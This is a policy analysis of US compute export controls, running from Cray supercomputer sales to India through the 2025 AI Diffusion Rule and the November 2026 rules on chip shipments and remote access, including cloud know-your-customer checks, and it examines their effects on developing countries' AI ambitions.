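India's difficulties began before the tiers existed. In November 1987 K. Natwar Singh, a foreign affairs minister, told parliament that the United States would release a Cray XMP-14, from the leading American supercomputer company, but not the larger XMP-24. He said the smaller model met India's needs and used the same processors as the larger one, according to the record of the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1987). NCMRWF, the Indian weather-forecasting centre that received the machine, lists it with one processor and four million words of memory. The centre dedicated it in March 1989, 16 months after Singh's statement.

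The sale came with strict conditions. The computer was India's main machine for forecasting the weather, and it remained under direct American security for five years, until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram, 1996, *Fray over Cray*).

India did not get the more powerful machines it wanted. India Environment Portal's *Giga hit or mega flop?* reports that the United States refused to sell India a Cray Y-MP. Another deal collapsed in the early 1990s over fears about nuclear weapons. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), a page on Cray's history, reproduces a March 1993 news story about the $10 million computer from that deal, which was sitting unwanted in Cray's Wisconsin factory. According to the page's title, the machine became obsolete during the delay.

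Meanwhile, India had set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build its own supercomputers. Its first, PARAM, divided calculations among many processors in parallel. According to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993), C-DAC built it within three years, using 300 person-years of work and 370 million rupees. An advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees. India Environment Portal's copy of *Fray over Cray* reports that C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs by 1996, four of them abroad.

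PARAM is good evidence that a refusal can push a latecomer to develop its own technology, but weaker evidence that the latecomer loses nothing. India spent more on its first machine than a Cray would have cost, though later sales spread that expense. American computers could still run ten times as fast as a later PARAM. C-DAC could also build a useful supercomputer from processors that were easy to buy, an option that may not be open to every latecomer today.

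When Washington relaxed its restrictions in the mid-1990s, Cray returned to the Indian market with much better machines. This was good news for weather forecasters but not for the dozen or so Indian institutions that built supercomputers, because the export limits had protected them from their strongest competitor. C-DAC's Vijay Bhatkar questioned whether opening up was wise.

### What buyers below the frontier still faced

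Higher limits removed the licence requirement for many computers, but they did little for buyers who wanted faster ones. In 2006 a tier 3 buyer still had to sign a security safeguard plan as part of any licence application, even for parts to upgrade an existing computer. American officials also had to inspect many computers after delivery. In January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, including some for computers that no longer needed a licence.

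The limits also fell further behind the frontier even as they rose. IBM's record-holding supercomputer in January 2005 ran at 92 trillion operations per second, or about 28 WT at the weight for ordinary processors. That was 37 times the limit introduced the following year. In January 2018 India's fastest computer was a Cray with a peak speed of 4,000 trillion operations per second, according to *India Installs Multi-Petaflop Supercomputers at Two Weather and Climate Centers* (Feldman, 2018). At the same weight, that was 75 times the limit then in force.

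Officials adjusted the limits to keep up with ordinary servers, which improved more slowly than the best supercomputers. An AI threshold could likewise rise more slowly than the compute used for training. If regulators doubled the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold every two years, a national programme that doubled its compute every year would still eventually cross it.

### How far the comparison holds

The history of supercomputer export limits supports the defenders' prediction that thresholds will rise, but those limits had a different purpose from a threshold for dangerous AI. According to GAO, they were meant to keep a military advantage over potential adversaries and to deny them technology for weapons of mass destruction. Because an advantage is relative, the government could let others buy faster machines as American computers improved and still stay ahead. A regulator worried about a particular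 AI capability instead has an incentive to lower the threshold over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach that capability.

The aim of denying weapons technology was closer to a limit on dangerous capability, and governments still raised the threshold. But a computer was only part of what a weapons programme needed. Simulating a nuclear explosion also required closely guarded codes and data from real tests, while a personal computer was enough to design a rudimentary bomb. A threshold low enough to prevent such designs would have covered almost every computer on sale. An AI model might supply more of the missing expertise by itself, which would give governments a stronger reason to keep the threshold low.

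Clustering is also less of a problem for a training threshold, because splitting a run across more chips does not reduce its total compute. The old enforcement problem would return only if developers could cross the threshold using ordinary hardware.

The commercial pressures differ too. A low export limit reduced leading American companies' sales, so they lobbied to raise it. A low training threshold mostly adds costs for companies behind the leaders, and the pressure to raise the EU's threshold has come from France and Germany on behalf of local firms.

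The United States had also introduced separate licences for advanced AI chips by the time it raised the general computer limit to 70 WT in 2023. A latecomer could therefore benefit from the higher limit while a newer control still covered the hardware it needed.

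## Chip export licences and the countries they reach

American licences for AI chips work much like the old supercomputer licences, except that the performance limit applies to each chip rather than the whole computer. Since 19 November 2026 the requirement has extended to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because US officials think chips sold there are unusually likely to end up in China. Lokshin found that Malaysia and Brazil are among the three developing economies that attract the most data-centre investment, so the change affects latecomers that were doing comparatively well.

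### How a licence works

The exporter applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, giving details of the chips, their destination and the customer. The bureau usually consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy, then approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses it. The customer can supply information but depends on the exporter to pursue the application.

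Whether a chip sale needs an export licence depends mainly on the chip's performance and destination, not on the size of any training run. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, just above the main limit of 4,800. At 40% utilisation, one A100 performs about 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. The supplier would need the same licence to sell the chip to a hospital that only wanted to run finished models.

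Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) notes that the new rule also covers chips that American companies design but have made abroad, as Nvidia does with most of its chips. The United States claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on its technology, and Morrison Foerster note that the new rule still applies that claim worldwide.

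The licence requirement continues after delivery, covering resale abroad and transfers within a listed country. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur, for example, would need a US licence to sell used H100s to a university across town.

A buyer waiting for a licence can try to rent chips. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 H100s for six months costs about $8.8 million, more than half the $14 million cost of a 10^25 FLOP run. A buyer that hopes to catch up also falls further behind while it waits, because the largest training runs have recently been doubling in size roughly every six months.

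A buyer who is refused a licence could use weaker chips instead. A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) just under 1,600 falls outside the control but has only a tenth of an H100's speed at 16 bits. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,500 of these chips instead of 3,250 H100s, along with far more networking equipment and probably much more electricity.

Officials can also approve very large orders. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. On the earlier assumptions, the chips in either order could perform more than 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A latecomer that needs a licence can therefore still train above every threshold now in force if Washington approves.

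### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, sorted countries into three tiers:

- **First tier:** the United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, South Korea, Germany and France, could buy chips with few restrictions.
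- **Second tier:** most of the world, including Switzerland, India, Brazil, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, faced national caps.
- **Third tier:** countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and Macau remained largely cut off.

The caps limited the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips a country imported. Dividing a cap by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

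| Allowance in the second tier | Limit (total TPP) | Equivalent in H100s | Compute in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. A university could have used a year's allowance of such orders to train a model with nearly as much compute as Apertus.

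The national cap would also have left room for serious AI work, since a second-tier country could have acquired many times the 3,250 H100s needed for a 10^25 FLOP run. But a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days would have taken 65% of its three-year chip allowance, and by June 2025 xAI's Colossus cluster already had three times the full allowance. Companies that met American security requirements could apply for separate, larger allocations, so a country that wanted to compete at the frontier would have needed the US government to approve its data-centre operators.

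This cap was the closest the United States has come to limiting how far latecomers in general could catch up. It would have applied to Switzerland even if no chip had ever been smuggled out of the country. The same rule introduced export controls on the weights of certain models.

The caps never took effect in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests, according to Morrison Foerster, from industry and from American partners and allies. However, the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the November 2026 rule turned the earlier guidance into a formal rescission.

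### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaced the worldwide licence requirement with a narrower one. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication and the public can comment afterwards, until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies.

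One part of the rule deals with Chinese and other restricted companies that rent chips in foreign data centres. A separate part covers shipments to two sets of countries, whatever the customer's nationality, with an exemption for American companies.

The first set consists of country groups already listed in export law. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule restores earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4 and for arms-embargoed countries. D:1 lists countries that raise national-security concerns, and D:4 lists those that raise missile-technology concerns. The two groups have long included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Egypt, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan.

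Several of these countries are serious candidates for catching up. In Saudi Arabia, Aramco trained the Metabrain model. Armenia has a 50,000-GPU project, and Kyrgyzstan could produce computing at the lowest cost of any country in Lokshin's model.

The second set is the five countries added in November. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Switzerland, India and South Korea are on neither list, but the US government could add them without passing a law, whether or not anyone trains a larger model.

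Shipments to the five countries need no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the required reports are filed. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The table shows how the licence requirement would apply to four buyers, assuming none serves Chinese or other restricted customers.

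| Buyer | H100-class chips | Compute in 90 days | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University in Malaysia | 8 | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP | yes |
| Brazilian government laboratory | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | yes |
| Switzerland's supercomputing centre | 11,000 | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | no |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | no, if the reports are filed |

The two buyers that need a licence are the smallest, whereas a compute threshold would put the heaviest duties on the buyers that could do the largest training runs.

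The new rule also appears to make no allowance for small orders. Morrison Foerster report that it removes several of the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions, and the one they name as surviving is for chip manufacturing. A Malaysian laboratory that wants a single server may therefore be worse off than under the much broader Diffusion Rule of 2025, which would have let it buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

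The exemption gives American companies an advantage over local ones. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes a two-tier system in Singapore, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If a Singaporean company and an American one opened identical data centres, the American company could install its chips while the Singaporean one waited for permission.

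A start-up that only needs computing time may hardly be affected, since it can rent from the American company. The exemption is little help to a government that wants to own its infrastructure, because it makes it easier to place AI chips in the country only if their owner is American. Many sovereign AI programmes want to avoid that arrangement.

### The evidence that chips reach China

The rule's stated reason for listing all five countries is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means that a buyer imports chips legally and then sends them on to someone who could not have bought them. The public evidence of diversion is strongest for Singapore and Malaysia, and much of it concerns one company.

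Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. Johnson cites reports that a former executive helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The United States is investigating whether anyone used the company to get round export controls, and Malaysia is investigating its local unit. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies the allegations.

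Authorities were examining Megaspeed well before the new rule. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several firms, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations when buying servers. In June 2025, American officials inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents in Singapore to check how it was using the chips. According to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), the former executive eventually received a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information, and Singapore barred her from returning.

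Shipping controlled chips to China without a licence was already illegal, but Garekar points out that Chinese companies could legally use chips in a Malaysian data centre until the United States acted in November 2026. Megaspeed's size and its Chinese customers therefore show that the earlier controls had a large gap, though they do not prove that chips left the region. Requiring a licence for shipments to Malaysia addresses smuggling more directly than remote use, which the rule deals with separately.

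In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global chip revenue but only 1% of the chips in use. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because sellers send them straight to their final destinations. This would produce the same gap even if every destination were legal. Chips are hard to trace from sales records, which may be why American officials prefer to approve shipments in advance.

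Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that his government had not received evidence of illegal re-exports by data-centre tenants. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. Washington may have evidence it has not shared, but without seeing it, outsiders cannot tell whether diversion is common in Malaysia or limited to a few companies.

The public case for including Brazil is even weaker. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the rule does not explain why Brazil is listed with four South-East Asian countries. Its best guess is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, has planned a large data centre. If that is the reason, every Brazilian university and company that wants its own advanced chips faces a licence requirement because of one project.

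### How governments responded

Singapore offered almost at once to cooperate, with Wong saying on 17 November that his government could help the United States check how companies there use their chips. He thought Singapore could manage the effect on shipments passing through, and was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centres. The two countries agreed the same day to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. A government with well-resourced customs and police can offer Washington a lot in return for easier licences.

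Malaysia has fewer records to offer and more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Johari told operators to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction", but he wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that customs and enforcement agencies will help review past shipments.

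Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim raised Malaysia's position on the related conditions for chip makers with President Trump in Manila. According to The Straits Times, he wants to use the role of American companies as leverage in the negotiations, and mentioned Google's $15 billion project in Malaysia. That may help keep investment coming, but Google already qualifies for the exemption, and it is Malaysian operators that need easier licences.

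Brazil's government said it was assessing the impact. Queiroz expects the rule to affect both the federal supercomputer and the private data centres that Brazil is trying to attract through an incentive scheme called Redata. An American investor using the scheme could bring in chips without a licence, while a Brazilian investor would need one, so the incentives may favour foreign owners.

These governments have reason to cooperate even if they think the rule is unfair. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. A country could therefore face tighter limits because of how its companies handle chips, even if it does nothing to increase its own training compute.

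### Whether these controls belong in an argument about thresholds

Defenders of frontier-only rules can reply that chip export licences are security controls against China, so a safety law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP should not be blamed for a customs problem in Johor.

The official record mostly supports them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule is meant to prevent buyers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes China had been exploiting and to protect America's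 lead in AI. Neither statement presents the rule as a way to enforce a safety threshold.

According to the chip rule, computing power on this scale could help train models for use in weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which are also among the dangers that frontier safety laws address. But the chip rule depends on who might get the hardware, while a safety law with a threshold applies to any developer that trains a large enough model.

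That difference counts against the critics' stronger claim that thresholds lead to access controls. It does not affect their more modest claim that access controls already constrain small developers, because a Malaysian laboratory waits just as long whatever the licence is for.

The description "aimed at China" fits the November rule reasonably well, although the case for including Brazil is hard to assess. It fits the Diffusion Rule less well, because that rule's national caps would have limited Switzerland and India no matter how well they guarded their chips. The US government dropped the caps after American companies and allies objected, much as it had raised the old supercomputer limits under pressure from industry.

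The effect of the November rule will depend on how often officials refuse licences and how long they take to decide. If a Malaysian university can get its server approved in a few weeks, the rule will mostly add paperwork. If approval takes a year, the university will probably rent from an American cloud company instead, and that company will own the hardware even though no licence was refused.

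## Identity checks and licences for renting chips remotely

A developer that cannot buy advanced chips can often rent them remotely, and in most of the world it still needs no licence. But since 19 November 2026, American export controls have restricted large rentals by companies from China and about twenty other countries. To comply, data centre operators must find out who owns their customers, including customers from countries the restriction does not cover.

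### Why renting was not an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that using a chip over a network generally involves no export, re-export or transfer. The customer sends data to the machine and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is.

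The Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The bureau treated software similarly. A company could let foreigners run a program on its American server without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download the program.

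These opinions became much more important once the United States began restricting AI chips in 2022. Freshfields reports that data-centre operators in parts of South-East Asia and the Middle East built businesses around renting chips to customers in places like China.

The opinions also helped latecomers. Pakistan is in one of the country groups whose buyers need a licence for advanced chips, so a Pakistani university would have needed one to buy a server with eight H100s. But it could rent such a server abroad for 90 days for about $35,000.

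### The customer checks proposed in 2024

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a provider to verify who its customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed one for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, such as Amazon and Microsoft. A provider would have had to work out which of its customers were foreign and collect the following from each of them:

- name and address;
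- means and source of payment;
- email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer used the service.

The provider would also have had to verify this information, identify the customer's owners and keep the records for two years after the account closed. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to run the same checks. The proposal set no minimum size and covered free trials, so a student in Nairobi who wanted to try a single chip would have needed an identity check, just like a company renting 10,000.

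A separate, much narrower reporting duty would have required a provider to tell the department within 15 days if it learned that a foreign customer might be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have covered the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run and the security of the model's parameters.

The department left the technical definition of such a model for later, but President Biden's 2023 executive order supplied a provisional one, which covered runs of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. The proposal therefore required identity checks for every foreign customer, but reports only for runs above a frontier threshold.

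The department had not finalised the rule when Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the order behind the reporting duty. His administration could still have kept the proposed identity checks, which rested on an earlier order that Trump had signed in January 2021 because foreign hackers were using American cloud accounts.

The US administration has mostly imposed customer checks one deal at a time. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the administration has attached many of the know-your-customer requirements from the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule to individual licences and agreements with particular countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of the licence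 for certain chips sold to China.

The checks a latecomer faces depend on where it rents. One data centre operator may require only a credit card, while another may have promised the US government that it will vet every customer.

### The case for checking customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) make the best-known argument for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in cloud computing, which they present as a gentler alternative to chip controls. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, they proposed that the US government require these checks, borrowing the idea from banking, where institutions verify their clients' identities to detect money laundering.

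Egan and Heim argue that governments can control remote access to chips more precisely than chip sales. Once an exporter has shipped a chip, the government has little say over what the buyer does with it. A cloud provider can limit how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time. A government that trusted these controls could allow a foreign laboratory to rent enough chips for ordinary research, even if it would not let the laboratory buy them.

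They also wanted to spare small developers, so their scheme would use a threshold that changes over time to cover high-risk frontier training while burdening other customers as little as possible. The Commerce Department's proposal, by contrast, would have checked every foreign customer.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and several colleagues, describes four jobs for compute providers:

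- keeping AI systems and infrastructure secure;
- keeping records that help governments see who is using large amounts of compute;
- verifying what customers are doing;
- acting against customers who break the rules.

The paper argues that providers could do much of this without looking at a customer's data or model. They already know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and they can often tell from technical measurements whether the customer is training a model or running one to answer users' questions. A provider could then estimate training compute with the hardware formula and focus only on very large runs.

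This makes a frontier-only scheme technically plausible, although providers would still have to check smaller customers to catch large training runs split into smaller rentals. The paper also describes international adoption as essential, because developers could otherwise rent chips in countries without the scheme.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, a more direct answer to the 2009 opinion. The bill would add remote access to the activities that the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

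The *Remote Access Security Act* bill (Congressional Record, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. It covers purposeful, knowing, reckless and negligent access. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to American national security or foreign policy.

The bill has no compute threshold and names no chips or countries. According to Freshfields, the Bureau of Industry and Security would decide those details in later regulations, which could cover anything from a narrow set of uses to a wide range of technology. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the security risk and economic effects of any planned rule, but would not need their approval.

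Supporters described a narrower bill than the one they passed. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that remote access meant access by people from countries of concern, specifically Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The bill refers only to "a foreign person", which includes someone in Kenya or Switzerland. Nothing in the debate suggests that members wanted to restrict such customers, but a future secretary could do so without returning to Congress.

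Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the bill's purpose as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Applied consistently, this principle could affect many countries besides China. The Malaysian university and the Brazilian government laboratory that now need licences to import chips can still rent them, but a rule that treated rentals like purchases would take away that alternative.

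The Senate has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which went to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats among the supporters of the Senate version. Carnegie India reports that an earlier version passed the House in 2024 and then stalled in the Senate. The current bill faces opposition from industry groups and from foreign governments wary of giving the US such broad power over an international service.

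In July 2026 Freshfields gave the bill a meaningful chance of becoming law, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill. Its text is among the amendments filed with the House Rules Committee (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) lists three chip bills that senators were expected to add to the defence bill, but this one is not among them.

### The 12 million TPP limit

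The Commerce Department went ahead without the new law. Under section 744.24 of the export regulations, which the November rule added, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

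Morrison Foerster report that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 in combined total processing performance (TPP), the measure used for chip exports. For H100s, the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25, and about a third of the compute used to train Apertus. It is slightly more than the estimate for SK Telecom's A.X K1, so a Chinese company could still train a model on that scale without its provider needing a licence under this section. The rental would cost about $3.3 million.

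The comparison with the EU threshold depends on how long the rental lasts. The table shows how the two limits can differ in their effect on the same D:5 customer, if it is the only such customer in the data centre.

| Rental | Combined TPP | Training compute at 40% utilisation | Above the 12 million TPP limit? | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s for 90 days | 127,000 | 2.5 × 10^22 | no | no |
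| 1,000 H100s for one day | 15.8 million | 3.4 × 10^22 | yes | no |
| 1,000 H100s for 90 days | 15.8 million | 3.1 × 10^24 | yes | no |
| 700 H100s for two years | 11.1 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | no | yes |

Read literally, the export rule could therefore require a licence for a one-day experiment but not for a two-year training run. The limit could also become easier to reach over time. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough to reach it, and if computing prices keep halving every 2.1 years, renting that much capacity for 90 days will cost about $600,000 in five years.

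The licence requirement can also apply after the chips have been delivered. If a data centre starts serving D:5 customers above the limit, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. The rule also covers American chips that a foreign manufacturer has built into its own servers. Officials will review applications case by case.

Chips located in the United States remain a gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes section 744.24 as a rule about shipments to overseas data centres, and a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap by regulating the access itself. It would also put the controls on firmer legal ground. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says that recent chip controls exposed what many saw as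 a gap in the bureau's authority over cloud computing.

### How customers are counted together

A company cannot stay under the limit by spreading its work across connected buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning facilities that operate as a single system by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them.

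It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all D:5 customers in a data centre combined. Wiley's summary refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster refer to "companies". The rule's introduction uses both the singular and the plural. Morrison Foerster name the limit and the method of adding up capacity as key issues to raise during the public comment period.

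Whether the limit applies to each customer or to all D:5 customers combined could matter a great deal to a small customer. Suppose a data centre already rents 755 H100s to Chinese companies, and a university in the Democratic Republic of the Congo asks for eight. If the limit applies to each customer, the university uses about 1% of it. If all D:5 customers count together, the request brings the total to 763 chips and the data centre needs a licence, so the operator would probably turn the university away.

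Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity they provide to D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. This would make the accounting easier but would also put the Congolese university in the same facility as Chinese companies that could use up the limit.

### The exception and the deadline

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception is most useful to large Chinese internet companies such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance. A university in Haiti that wanted a large cluster for medical research would not qualify for the exception.

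The exception also creates a problem for data centres, because the same chips can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next. An operator that relies on the exception needs a way to know what its customer is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers can tell training from ordinary use, but telling two kinds of training apart without examining the customer's work could be harder.

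Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop the service or "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if officials take too long. An operator in Malaysia or another latecomer country might lose much of its revenue if it lost its Chinese customers. Local laboratories could benefit for a while if the operator had to rent out the empty capacity cheaply.

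### What the rule means for Kenya, China and the Congo

The Commerce Department takes Country Group D:5 from the State Department's list of arms embargoes, so its membership changes from time to time. Nicaragua joined in 2024, for example, and the State Department lifted Cambodia's embargo in November 2025. In recent years the group has included:

- **Africa:** Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe.
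- **Asia and the Middle East:** Afghanistan, China, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Myanmar, North Korea and Syria.
- **Europe:** Belarus and Russia.
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

This group of countries is a convenient legal category that includes China, but it also includes nine of the 25 countries that the World Bank classified as low-income in 2025: Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, North Korea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Syria. Many of the embargoes were responses to civil wars or repression and had nothing to do with AI.

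The table compares companies headquartered in Kenya, China and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The rented chips are in an overseas data centre with no other D:5 customers, and none of the companies has a parent company in another country.

| Headquarters | Rents 8 H100s | Rents 1,000 H100s | Buys 8 H100s for use at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | no licence | no licence | no licence |
| China | no licence | licence, except for a commercial recommender system | licence |
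| Democratic Republic of the Congo | no licence | licence, except for a commercial recommender system | licence |

Kenya is outside the relevant country groups, so a Kenyan company can rent as much computing power as it can afford. The rule mainly affects it indirectly, through ownership checks. Data centres must investigate direct and indirect ownership by people in D:5 countries and Macau, so they have to check Kenyan companies too. A start-up in Nairobi whose parent company has its headquarters in Mogadishu would count as Somali, and Somalia is a D:5 country.

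The Chinese and Congolese companies are in the same legal position but have very different needs. A Chinese AI company may want tens of thousands of chips and can afford lawyers. Renting 1,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $4.3 million, which is far beyond the budget of most Congolese universities. The 12 million TPP limit is therefore mostly theoretical for them, which is consistent with the view that money is the real constraint.

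The purchase rule is much stricter than the rental rule because it applies even to a single chip. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that the licence requirement covers companies from D:5 countries and Macau wherever they operate. If the Congolese company opened an office in Nairobi, the supplier would need a licence to sell it a server that a Kenyan company could buy freely. Renting therefore matters more to the Congolese company than to the Kenyan one.

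Separate American sanctions already block many services to customers in Iran, North Korea and Cuba. In most of the African countries in the group, sanctions target particular people and organisations. In practice, an ordinary university's access there depends on whether cloud companies continue to serve it.

### What happened when banks had to check their customers

Cloud know-your-customer (KYC) rules copy those for banks, so banks offer the best available evidence on this question. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to check their clients and allows large fines for mistakes. After regulators tightened enforcement in the early 2010s, many banks closed accounts in places they considered risky, a practice known as de-risking.

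In 2013 Barclays announced that it would close the accounts of most money-transfer companies it served in Britain, including Dahabshiil, a major channel for money that Somalis abroad sent to their families. In 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled a large share of transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of its Somali money-transfer companies. Neither bank had to show that the families receiving the money had done anything wrong.

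The withdrawal went well beyond Somalia. In the World Bank's 2015 survey, *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking*, about half of the national banking authorities and three-quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships, in which banks hold accounts with each other to make international payments. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), in *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks*, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money.

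The effect on payments was smaller. Rice and colleagues found that the total value of payments rose over the same period, so other banks evidently took over much of the business. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found that when an international body publicly listed a country as high-risk, the number of payments the country received from abroad fell by up to 10%, but the number it sent did not change.

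The same incentives could apply to cloud companies. Suppose a thorough ownership check costs a provider $5,000 and the provider earns a 10% margin. Renting out eight H100s for 90 days brings in about $35,000, for a profit of $3,500, which is less than the cost of the check. Renting out 1,000 for the same period earns a profit of about $430,000, so the check hardly matters. Such a provider would drop the Congolese university but keep its large Chinese customers if it could get a licence for them.

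Cloud customers are less vulnerable than bank customers to losing service. A payment to Somalia needs a bank with a connection to the country, whereas a Somali company can rent chips from any provider in the world that will accept its payment. Banks also had other reasons to leave small markets, including low profits and stricter capital requirements, so customer checks explain only part of their withdrawal. A cloud provider can also check a customer once and then serve it for years.

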